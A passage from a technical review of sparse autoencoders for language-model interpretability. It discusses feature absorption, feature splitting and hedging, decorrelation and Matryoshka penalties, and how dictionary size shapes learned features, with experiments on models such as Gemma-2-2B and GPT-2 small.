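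Now let latent 1 be "dog" and latent 2 be "labrador". "Labrador" is never on when "dog" is off, so the right side is 0. The pair can satisfy the condition only if $\cos\theta = 1$, meaning the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a complete "dog" latent and a separate "labrador" latent, even if the network stores the two concepts in orthogonal directions.

The instability comes from a small step towards absorption, which lowers the "dog" latent slightly whenever "labrador" is on and tilts the "labrador" direction towards "dog" to compensate. For each unit of activity shifted, the L1 penalty on the input initially falls by $1-\cos\theta$. If "labrador" sometimes fired without "dog", the same step would push the "dog" latent below zero on those inputs. Keeping it non-negative would mean raising its activity everywhere, which would increase the penalty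 by more than the step reduces it. When the concepts are strictly nested, "labrador" never fires without "dog", so this obstacle does not arise.

A dictionary can avoid activating a "dog" latent and a breed latent on the same input in two ways. It can drop "dog" and give each breed its own latent, which is feature splitting, or it can keep a latent for "dog, but none of the breeds that have latents", which is absorption. Both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. Dorrell proves that such categories are stable if their directions are orthogonal and some inputs activate none of them. If, together, the categories cover no more than half of the inputs, they are stable whatever the angles between their directions.

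If exactly one category is active on each input, orthogonal latents are unstable. With $K$ equally common categories, for example, moving the decoder's bias to their centre shortens every code from 1 to $\sqrt{1-1/K}$. The directions measured from that centre are then slightly more than 90° apart.

The condition doesn't directly limit correlation. Two latents can meet it even if they usually fire together, as long as each is sometimes clearly active while the other is off. A latent for San Francisco could therefore coexist with one for California if some texts activated only the San Francisco latent, although the L1 penalty might still cause partial absorption. The objective mainly discourages nesting, and adding a decorrelation penalty on activations would also discourage correlation.

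A related condition limits which concepts a dictionary can leave out without changing the directions of its latents. If it has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, and "labrador" appears only with "dog", the "dog" direction must include some of the "labrador" direction. But a concept that varies widely while each latent is off can remain in the reconstruction error without changing those directions.

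### First letters in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They prompted the model to name the first letter of a word and recorded the model's activations at that word. For comparison, they used labelled examples to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the first letter from the same activations.

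In one SAE at layer 3, a latent seemed to represent "starts with S". As a classifier, it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually did, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

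They then set each active latent to zero in turn. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other. After they subtracted the probe's direction from that latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent therefore affected spelling through the parent's direction, which it had absorbed.

Chanin and colleagues measured how common this is by finding words that the probe classified correctly but on which no first-letter latent activated. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one other latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and had a clearly dominant effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs trained on Llama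 3.2 1B and L1 SAEs trained on Qwen2 0.5B.

Shi and colleagues report that the highest average absorption rates were about 0.35, but caution that the measure depends on three thresholds set by hand and that its false positive rate has not been estimated. Chanin and colleagues think it probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores parent latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorption. It also works only up to layer 17, because in later layers the letter information has already moved to another position.

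First-letter spelling is close to a worst case for an SAE. A token's first letter never changes, so whenever a latent for a single token is active, the latent for its first letter should be active too. Concepts that overlap more loosely should be affected less, but these experiments do not measure how much less.

### Testing the condition on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the coexistence condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of a sample of about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the corpus used to train the SAE. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. A partial search through sets of up to 100 latents also found no violations.

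This test is easier to pass than the number of pairs suggests. When a latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens is active, its activation is typically about 200 times its average over all tokens. The condition never requires a ratio above 2, so one ordinary firing while the parent is off is usually enough to pass. In practice, the pairwise test detects little besides strict nesting, and most unrelated latents would pass it by chance.

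Passing also doesn't mean that the SAE has avoided absorption, because absorption is one way to pass. The result shows that the finished dictionary satisfies a constraint of its objective, but not whether training shaped the latents to fit the constraint or the network's features already satisfied it.

Dorrell also applied the same SAE to activations for which it was not trained, to show that the test can fail.

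| GPT-2 layer | Unexplained variance | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Violations generally increase with distance from layer 8, but a few latents account for many of them. Of the 22 violations at layer 6, 18 share one parent latent. At layer 8, this parent fires on 6–38% of tokens in each of the first 40 positions of a text. At layer 6, it fires on every token in those positions, so latents active only early in a text become its "children".

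Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no pairwise violations, but German and French Wikipedia and computer code did. One parent latent normally responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French text it fires so widely that a latent for words like "as" and "like" never fires without it. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces becomes the parent of one that normally fires on islands and beaches. These pairs are not nested on OpenWebText. The violations therefore show that the dictionary no longer fits the data, and the condition is useful for detecting a poor fit. They are not evidence of hierarchies inside GPT-2.

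### Composed features

Sparsity can also favour latents that combine independent concepts, such as a tree and a sidewalk. *Tree SAE* describes a latent for "red triangle" that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

Toy models show the effect. Suppose a small network represents two colours as opposite directions along one axis of a plane and two shapes as opposite directions along the other, and every input has one colour and one shape. SAEs trained on these activations mostly learn the four diagonals, each of which represents a combination such as "red triangle". They learn the diagonals even more cleanly when the strengths of colour and shape vary independently.

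The L1 penalty explains this preference. When colour and shape are equally strong, one diagonal latent has a smaller penalty than two separate ones, as it did for the joint points in the two-point example. If the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the penalty for separate latents averages 1. The penalty for a diagonal dictionary is $\sqrt2$ times the larger strength, which averages $\sqrt2\times\tfrac23\approx 0.94$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the diagonal one has the lower loss in both cases.

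One objection is that the diagonals are the data's principal directions, so an SAE that finds them has succeeded, and the experimenter's preference for colours and shapes is arbitrary. This is persuasive when the strengths are always equal, because every activation then lies on a diagonal and nothing in the data favours the axes.

The objection is weaker, however, when the strengths are independent. The activations then fill a square whose sides are parallel to the colour and shape axes. Their variance is the same in every direction, so PCA would not single out the diagonals. The coordinates are statistically independent along the axes but dependent along the diagonals, so a method that finds independent components could recover the original features. The L1 penalty selects the diagonals because the activations extend furthest along them.

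Inputs with only a colour or only a shape favour separate latents, since a diagonal dictionary needs two latents to represent each of them. By the same calculation, separate latents give a lower loss once such inputs make up about 22% of the data. Yet even when they made up 75%, SAEs in the toy experiments found the true features only some of the time. Since the true features would have had the lower loss, this failure suggests that training got stuck in worse solutions.

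### The strength of the penalty

The weight of the sparsity penalty can determine whether a dictionary represents a general concept or its special cases. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) models a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its children. Each child has the direction $v+\alpha r_i$, where $v$ is shared by all fruits and $r_i$ is specific to that child. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for every active latent.

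Suppose $k$ children are active at once. One latent per child reconstructs the activation exactly and costs $\lambda k$. A single "fruit" latent costs only $\lambda$ but misses the individual parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2k$. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2=0.5$ and three active children, the threshold is 0.75. Above it, the dictionary with the lower loss has a latent for "fruit" but none for "apple". Below it, the dictionary with the lower loss has latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear" but none for "fruit". A third dictionary, with separate latents for $v$ and each $r_i$, would reconstruct the activation exactly, as one latent per child does, but it would need $k+1$ active latents instead of $k$, so its loss would always be higher.

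Zhang and colleagues also use "absorption" for the switch to the general latent, in which the parent replaces the children. In the first-letter experiments, a child takes over from the parent instead. TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data switched within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's individual parts.

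The evidence from a real model is less direct. In public SAEs for Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues compared how closely decoder directions matched parent concepts and their children. The differences followed the predicted order, with rank correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 on concept families they had not used to design the measure. But they did not retrain these SAEs with different penalties, so the correlations do not show that the penalty caused the pattern.

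The loss can even be lower for a dictionary that represents detail the data do not contain. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues, who drew points from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. For every penalty weight up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two latents. Someone choosing by the loss alone would therefore pick the larger dictionary, although the data contained only two clusters.

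### What each encoder can detect

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that the encoder's design imposes a further bias. Each latent has a receptive field, the region of activation space in which it fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK encoder keeps only the k largest activations, so each latent's receptive field depends on the other latents and can take a more flexible, cone-like shape. These shapes suit concepts that differ in angle, but fixing the number of active latents implicitly assumes that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

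One experiment tested the first assumption with clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. A flat boundary could separate the clusters far from the origin but not those close to it. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents that identified one of the outer clusters perfectly (an F1 score of 1), but their F1 scores for an inner cluster never exceeded 0.5. TopK SAEs had similar, mediocre average scores on both clusters.

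The test of the second assumption used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. A low $k` therefore explained too little of the variance in high-dimensional clusters, while a high $k$ used more latents than low-dimensional clusters needed. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs at least partly adjusted the number of active latents to each cluster.

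Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, which activates latents according to the distance between an activation and a set of learned reference points. It identified both test clusters in the plane perfectly. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. On a vision model, its latents were the most specific to the ten image classes tested.

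These comparisons suit SpaDE because it works by measuring distances, and they mostly treat concepts as separate clusters rather than as directions that add together. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts, and they do not claim that SpaDE is best in general. Their results show that two SAEs can miss different concepts in the same data, so a concept's absence from one SAE's dictionary is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

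### Whether the network has the structure anyway

A network may have structure that a biased method fails to find. Dorrell argues, for example, that because the objective splits hierarchies wherever they occur, a split dictionary is not evidence that the network has no hierarchy.

The first-letter experiments support this reply. No Gemma Scope latent matched the linear probes, so the activations contained first-letter information that the apparent first-letter latents missed. On "short", the parent latent's direction was present and affected the model's answer, even though the latent did not fire. Absorption had changed how the dictionary divided up the activation but left the parent's direction in the reconstruction. A researcher who knew which latents to group could recover most of the parent's firing pattern. However, the detailed causal test covers only one word and one latent, and a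 probe can detect information that a network never uses.

Researchers can also mistake a merge made by the network for an artefact of the SAE. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may itself merge features that often occur together. A merged latent would then describe the network correctly, even if it did not match the concepts a researcher had used to generate the data. Attributing the merge to the SAE therefore requires separate evidence that the network keeps the concepts apart. Chanin and colleagues could get this evidence for spelling because they knew which 26 letters to look for.

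## The view that sparsity needs an added penalty

If sparsity leads an SAE to absorb or merge concepts, an obvious remedy is to add another term to the loss. On this middle view, sparsity helps recover the true features but isn't enough without an added penalty. One reason, given in the forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, is that an L1 penalty may train latents to represent common combinations of features instead of the individual ones.

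Researchers have since proposed many such terms. Some push the decoder directions apart, and one reduces the correlation between the latents' activations. Both kinds can be called decorrelation penalties, but they can have opposite effects on nested concepts. Other terms change what the dictionary must reconstruct or how it divides the reconstruction among latents.

### Penalties on directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise each latent for its similarity to its nearest neighbour. At every training step they split the latents at random into $G$ chunks and add

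$$\frac{\gamma}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|C_g|}\sum_{i\in C_g}\Big(\max_{j\in C_g,\,j\ne i}\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2$$

to the loss. Chunks keep the cost down, since 65,536 latents form more than two billion pairs. With eight chunks, any given pair shares a chunk about once in eight steps, which is often enough over roughly 244,000 steps.

They trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and compared the result with a BatchTopK SAE of the same size. At an L0 of 70, the absorption rate fell by 0.17, or 65%, and the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower. Interpretability, scored by how well a language model could predict a latent's firing from a short description, stayed about the same. At layer 20, explained variance fell only from 0.843 to 0.836, while absorption fell from 0.220 to 0.095.

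In one example, a BatchTopK latent that fired only on "Queen" was close to the sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for the token "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. This is the expected result if OrtSAE undoes absorption, but Korznikov and colleagues selected examples that decomposed well.

The parent-and-child example shows why the penalty helps and why it may not eliminate absorption. The faithful dictionary has orthogonal directions, while those in the absorbed dictionary have a cosine of 0.71, so the penalty is lower for the faithful one. But if the child latent takes over a small share $\delta$ of the parent's direction, the L1 loss on inputs with both features falls by about $\delta$, while the squared cosine rises by about $\delta^2$. A little absorption therefore still lowers the total loss, however large $\gamma$ is. OrtSAE limits L0 instead of using L1, so this calculation doesn't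 apply to it directly, but it also reduced absorption without eliminating it.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalise every pair of directions instead of the closest ones. Their term uses the Gram matrix $D^\top D$, which contains the inner products of all the decoder directions:

$$\lambda\,\|\operatorname{tril}(D^\top D)\|_F^2=\lambda\sum_{i<j}(d_i^\top d_j)^2 .$$

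The Gram penalty can miss duplicates, even though it sounds stricter than OrtSAE's penalty. Take four directions of length 1 in a plane. If they are 45° apart, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, the squared cosines over all pairs add up to 2. If they are two copies of each axis, the sum is also 2, because two pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other four have a cosine of 0. The Gram penalty is therefore the same for both dictionaries. OrtSAE's penalty differs because it uses the squared cosine to the nearest neighbour, which is 0.5 in the first dictionary and 1 in the second.

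Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents on maths problems, applying the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each step. They then froze its decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and fine-tuned the language model around it. To test interventions, they replaced the latent for one male first name with the latent for another, in 3,960 combinations of names and problems. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers under the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% with no penalty. Accuracy on the maths problems did not differ significantly.

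Two other measures of interference were less consistent. Under the strongest penalty, the edited answers overlapped slightly more with the originals (0.773 against 0.763), and the sets of latents in use diverged slightly less. But both measures were worse at the two weaker penalties than with no penalty. Because the language model adapted to the SAE, the experiment shows that a network can learn to work with more nearly orthogonal features, but not that a plain SAE had misrepresented the original network.

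A third proposal compares encoders with decoders. If $E$ is the encoder matrix, row $i$ of $E$ determines what latent $i$ detects, and column $j$ of $D$ is what latent $j$ writes. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, add the bi-orthogonality term

$$\lambda\,\frac{\|ED-\operatorname{diag}(ED)\|_F}{m^2-m},$$

which discourages a latent from detecting what another latent has written. The directions of two latents may still be close, as long as the encoder can distinguish them.

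The SAE built by Muchane and colleagues has two levels, with each general latent controlling a small set of more specific ones. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE and showed less absorption, but the two-level design, rather than the orthogonality term, could account for both gains. The researchers say they are unsure whether the term works as intended. When they removed it in a smaller experiment on the model's output vectors, they saw no obvious loss of interpretability or hierarchy. They kept the term because it reduced the number of latents that never fired.

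### A penalty on activations

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, penalises correlations between the units' activations. The model has no decoder and no reconstruction loss. Its loss is

$$-\log\sum_j e^{-z_j}\;-\;\lambda_v\sum_j\log\operatorname{Var}(z_j)\;+\;\lambda_c\,\|\operatorname{Corr}(z)-I\|_F^2 .$$

Here a low value of $z_j$ means unit $j$ matches the input. The first term rewards having at least one good match, the second keeps units from becoming constant, and the third penalises correlations across a batch.

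Oursland trained 64 units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adding the third term reduced the sum of squared correlations from 1,875 to 29, which corresponds to a drop in the typical correlation between two units from about 0.68 to 0.08. Since the term penalises this sum directly, the drop confirms little more than that training worked. A linear classifier recognised digits from the units with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for an SAE with an L1 penalty. Oursland's units had a much higher reconstruction error than the SAE, at 0.143 compared with 0.026, though Oursland had to use the transposed encoder as a makeshift decoder.

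These results are weak evidence about language models. The images have 784 pixels, so 64 units do not form an overcomplete dictionary, and the SAE used for comparison had half of its units active on a typical image.

Oursland also argues that an ordinary SAE already discourages redundancy, because a duplicate latent adds nothing to the reconstruction and the L1 penalty should therefore suppress it. This argument fails for exact copies, because two copies at half strength have the same total L1 penalty as one at full strength. A limit on L0 does favour using only one of them.

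For nested concepts, a penalty on squared correlations between latents would favour absorption, whereas a penalty on directions opposes it. In the synthetic data of Chanin and colleagues, the parent fires on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. Two latents that track these features perfectly have a correlation of 0.40. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent latent does not fire when the child latent does, and the correlation is −0.11, so the penalty is smaller.

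### Pressures that are not decorrelation

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, leave out any term for angles or correlations. They order the latents and require several nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own:

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\Big\|x-b-\sum_{i\le m}z_i d_i\Big\|_2^2 .$$

The set $\mathcal M$ contains the sizes of the nested dictionaries. Every reconstruction uses the latents early in the order, so these tend to represent general concepts, while later latents can specialise.

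Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent latent but not the child latent. When both features are present, the activation is $a+c$. If the parent latent fires, the small dictionary misses only $c$, for a squared error of 1. If the parent latent does not fire because the child latent has absorbed it, the error is 2. Absorption therefore increases the reconstruction error, which it does not do under the ordinary loss. On synthetic data with a tree of features, the parent latents of a Matryoshka SAE stayed active when their child latents fired, while those of a plain SAE did not.

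The nested loss also introduces a distortion. The small dictionary has only one latent to cover both kinds of input, so its loss is lowest when the parent's direction tilts about 13° towards the child. The other terms in the loss counteract this tilt but don't remove the pressure towards it. This pressure is a form of feature hedging, which Korznikov and colleagues give as one reason to prefer their own penalty.

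Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, try to make a dictionary represent each concept with the same latent across many inputs. For each latent $i$, they find the latent $j$ with the closest direction and add the average of

$$\max(0,\cos(d_i,d_j))^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2+\|Z_j\|_2\big),$$

where $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations over a whole batch. The idea is that a concept's activations have a lower total norm when one latent carries them all than when two latents share them.

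Suppose 100 inputs contain the parent and 20 of them also contain the child. The cross-sample part of the loss, the sum of norms, is 14.5 for the faithful code and 15.3 for the fully absorbed one, so it favours the faithful code only slightly. It is lower than both, at 14.1, when the child latent absorbs a third of the parent's direction. The cosine factor rules out this compromise, because it is zero for the faithful dictionary and 0.5 for the fully absorbed one. Most of the pressure in this example therefore comes from separating directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their loss also encourages orthogonality. Their theoretical guarantee applies only above a threshold level of absorption, which 88.1% of the absorption pairs they examined exceeded.

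They compared the main methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The first three columns below are averages over five training runs. The KL score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when reconstructions replace the real activations, and a perfect score is 1. The last column, spurious correlation removal, measures how much less a profession classifier relies on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender, after the latents for that attribute are deleted.

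| Method | Mean cosine to nearest latent | Absorption rate | KL score | Spurious correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.035 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 0.086 |
| C2R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.105 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.117 |

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and the best score for removing spurious correlations, although their directions were closer together than those of OrtSAE or C2R. C2R had less absorption than OrtSAE, but the difference is within the uncertainty of the five runs. Matryoshka SAEs had a clearer disadvantage in explained variance. In the tests by Korznikov and colleagues at layer 20, they explained 81.1% of the variance, compared with 84.3% for BatchTopK and 83.6% for OrtSAE. On Llama-3-8B, the corresponding figures were 72.2%, 76.9% and 76.2%.

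Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalises latents that look like combinations of simpler parts. A second, much smaller SAE learns to reconstruct the decoder directions of the first. If $\hat d_i$ is its reconstruction of $d_i$, the main SAE's loss gains the term

$$\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i-\hat d_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is large when the directions are easy to reconstruct. Training alternates between the two SAEs, so the main one keeps moving away from whatever shared parts the small one has found. This acts on directions, but two latents can be nearly orthogonal to each other and still incur the penalty if both are mixtures of parts that many other latents use.

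Levinson compared the method with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, using 20,480 latents. At the chosen setting, the method reduced the average strength of co-occurrence between latents by 7.5% and raised an interpretability score by 7.6%, but it also raised squared reconstruction error by 9.3%. A latent for the word "too" split into one for "excessively" and one for "also".

Both gains are smaller than they sound. The interpretability score improved for only 51.6% of matched pairs of latents. The co-occurrence measure is the average absolute correlation between two latents' on–off patterns. It was 0.00227 for the ordinary SAE and about 0.00210 for the new one, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215. If those runs are comparable, the reduction from their average is closer to 2% than to 7.5%. Absorption can also lower this measure by making latents mutually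 exclusive, and Levinson did not report absorption rates.

### How far directions can be separated

No penalty can make all the directions orthogonal when there are more latents than dimensions. The Welch bound limits the average cosine as well as the largest one. It follows from the general form that Miller and colleagues state that the average squared cosine between different latents is at least

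$$\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)} .$$

For 16,384 latents and 768 dimensions, this is 0.00124, so at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of 0.035 or more. A similar bound applies to the bi-orthogonality term if each latent's encoder vector has a dot product of 1 with its decoder direction, because the matrix $ED$ has rank at most $n$.

Even when the cosine between two features is only 0.035, the effects add up across many features. Miller and colleagues prove that the error from editing a feature is bounded by an expression that grows with its squared cosines to all other features. Their analysis assumes a plain readout along each direction, as in the pentagon example. For $m$ latents in $n$ dimensions, the sum of these squared cosines, averaged over latents, is at least $m/n-1$, which is about 27 for 65,536 latents in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. If the interference is spread evenly, raising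 one latent by 1 then changes each of the other readouts by about 0.02. A penalty can keep each of these changes small, but the network still has to filter them out.

Plain SAEs are far from this limit. Hu and colleagues hold that sparsity itself pushes directions towards approximate orthogonality, but random directions also count as approximately orthogonal under the inner product they use. In the BatchTopK SAEs above, the average ordinary cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour is 0.33. It would be about 0.09 for the same number of random directions in a space of the same dimension. OrtSAE and C2R come close to 0.09.

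Whether a dictionary's directions should be orthogonal depends on the network. Suppose the network represents two independent features with directions $a$ and $b$ whose cosine is 0.5. An orthogonal dictionary could keep $a$ but would have to replace $b$ with $b_\perp$, the direction of the part of $b$ at right angles to $a$. Since $b=0.5\,a+0.87\,b_\perp$, both latents must fire whenever $b$ is present, even when $a$ is absent, which makes the latents correlated although the features are independent.

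Levinson's experiments show a similar failure at the highest penalty weight, where co-occurrence rose by 2.6% to 3.8% instead of falling, and reconstruction error rose by 13% to 20%. Levinson's explanation is that too strong a penalty forces directions apart even where their similarity reflects real structure in the data.

Ordinary cosine similarity may also be the wrong measure of separation. Muchane and colleagues note that orthogonal directions in a model's output vectors do not necessarily represent independent meanings. Before training their SAE, they rescaled these vectors to equalise the variance in all directions. Without this step, the SAE learned no meaningful features. A penalty on ordinary cosine similarity would separate different pairs of latents depending on whether the vectors had been rescaled.

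### What the metrics reward

Some of the reported gains follow almost directly from the penalty. OrtSAE and C2R both penalise the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour, so their low scores on that measure are expected, and a random dictionary would score even lower. The composition rate has the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues measure it by training a small SAE on the decoder directions and recording how much of their variance it explains. Random directions share no parts, so they would score well here too. OrtSAE reduced this rate by 15% at layer 12, but that alone doesn't show that its latents match concepts better.

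The count of new features is open to a similar doubt. Korznikov and colleagues found that 9% of OrtSAE's latents had no close match in the BatchTopK SAE, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's latents had none in OrtSAE. Some of the 9% may be dead latents, which never fire and whose directions the data no longer constrain. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents were dead, compared with 0.06% of BatchTopK's.

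Absorption rates are better evidence, because they depend on labelled first letters and on whether the general latent fires when it should. They still depend partly on angles, since a case counts only if the absorbing latent points partly along the probe's direction. But absorption and similarity between latents don't always change together. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026 while the mean cosine to the nearest latent rose to 0.57. On Qwen3-8B, a plain BatchTopK SAE had a mean cosine of 0.27 but an absorption rate of only 0.007.

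The same ablations show a weakness in automatic interpretability scores, because latents can be easy to describe even when the dictionary as a whole represents the network badly. Removing the cosine factor from C2R reduced the KL score from 0.963 to 0.844, the worst in the comparison, yet that dictionary had the highest interpretability score, 0.987.

Interventions are the most direct test of whether separated latents are more useful, and the results are mixed. OrtSAE and C2R both improved the removal of spurious correlations. But neither did noticeably better than BatchTopK on RAVEL, a benchmark that changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and checks that its other attributes stay the same. This suggests that overlapping directions are not the main obstacle to isolated edits, since a threefold drop in cosine similarity should otherwise have helped.

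The gains show that plain sparsity leaves some nested concepts entangled unnecessarily. OrtSAE and C2R more than halved absorption in Gemma-2-2B with almost no change in the KL score, so dictionaries for the same network's activations can have much less absorption than ordinary training produces. But decorrelation may not be what plain sparsity lacks, because Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption further without penalising angles or correlations.

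## How dictionary size changes the features

An ordinary SAE has one dictionary size, which the researcher chooses before training, while a Matryoshka SAE contains dictionaries of several sizes. The choice of size affects which concepts the latents seem to represent. In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary for the same layer had three latents in its place, an example of feature splitting. One fired on letters in base64, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text.

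A larger dictionary may show finer distinctions that the network makes. But extra latents can also lower the training loss by splitting or combining features in ways that don't match anything in the network.

### New concepts and refined ones

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents and the same L1 penalty weight. It used stitching, a method from *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask), which adds the output of a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and the paper calls it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the latent's information, so the sum counts it twice.

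The outcome depended mostly on how closely the latent's direction matched any direction in the smaller SAE, so a latent counted as novel if its highest cosine similarity was below 0.7. In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were novel relative to the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. Run-to-run variation explains little of the 43%, because 94% of latents had a match at the same threshold when the two SAEs were the same size.

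Adding all the novel latents cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. The difference in error between the two SAEs was 18%, so new information accounted for only about half of the improvement. The rest came from swapping old latents for their counterparts in the larger SAE. These swaps usually lowered L0, so the larger SAE represented similar information with fewer active latents.

Some of the replacements resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, so latents combine as well as split, as in the "red triangle" example. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which reconstructs the decoder directions of another SAE, as in Levinson's method. It had 2,304 meta-latents, used about four for each of 49,152 directions, and explained 55% of their variance. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous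 people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a 3,072-latent SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible features. There is strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence that the latents in large dictionaries are only combinations of other features. The 45% of variance that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained could include a direction specific to Einstein. Absorption would also produce a similar decomposition. If the Einstein latent fires in place of general latents for scientists and famous people, its direction will include theirs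 even if the network also has a separate feature for Einstein. Shi and colleagues also note that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights and does not test activations or interventions.

### Too few latents: feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes parts of the missing features into the latents for features that correlate with them.

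Their simplest example keeps the parent and child frequencies from the absorption experiments but uses an SAE with only one latent. As in the smallest dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE, the error is lowest when this latent tilts 13° from the parent's direction towards the child's. The tilt lowers the average squared error per firing of the parent from 0.20 to 0.15. The trained SAE's latent tilted by almost exactly 13°. In both the encoder and the decoder, the child's share of the latent was about a quarter of the parent's, close to the ratio of 0.24 that a 13° tilt implies.

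Reconstruction error causes this mixing, whereas sparsity pressure causes absorption. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent the mixing, because the child feature never appears without the parent, so the mixed latent fires no more often than a pure one.

Ordinary correlation is enough to cause hedging. In another test, the second feature fired in 20% of cases when the first was present and in 10% when it was absent. The SAE mixed the two features at an L1 weight of 0.001 but not at 0.1, because the mixed latent sometimes fired on the second feature alone and the stronger penalty discouraged this. When the percentages were reversed, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference. An SAE with two latents recovered both features in both cases, so the problem was the size of the dictionary, not the correlation.

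Chanin and colleagues then looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both this SAE and an unmodified copy. If an old latent had contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once a new latent represents the feature. Their score measures how far the old decoder directions shift within the space that the new ones span, minus the result for 64 random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the score was much higher for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents than for larger ones, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents.

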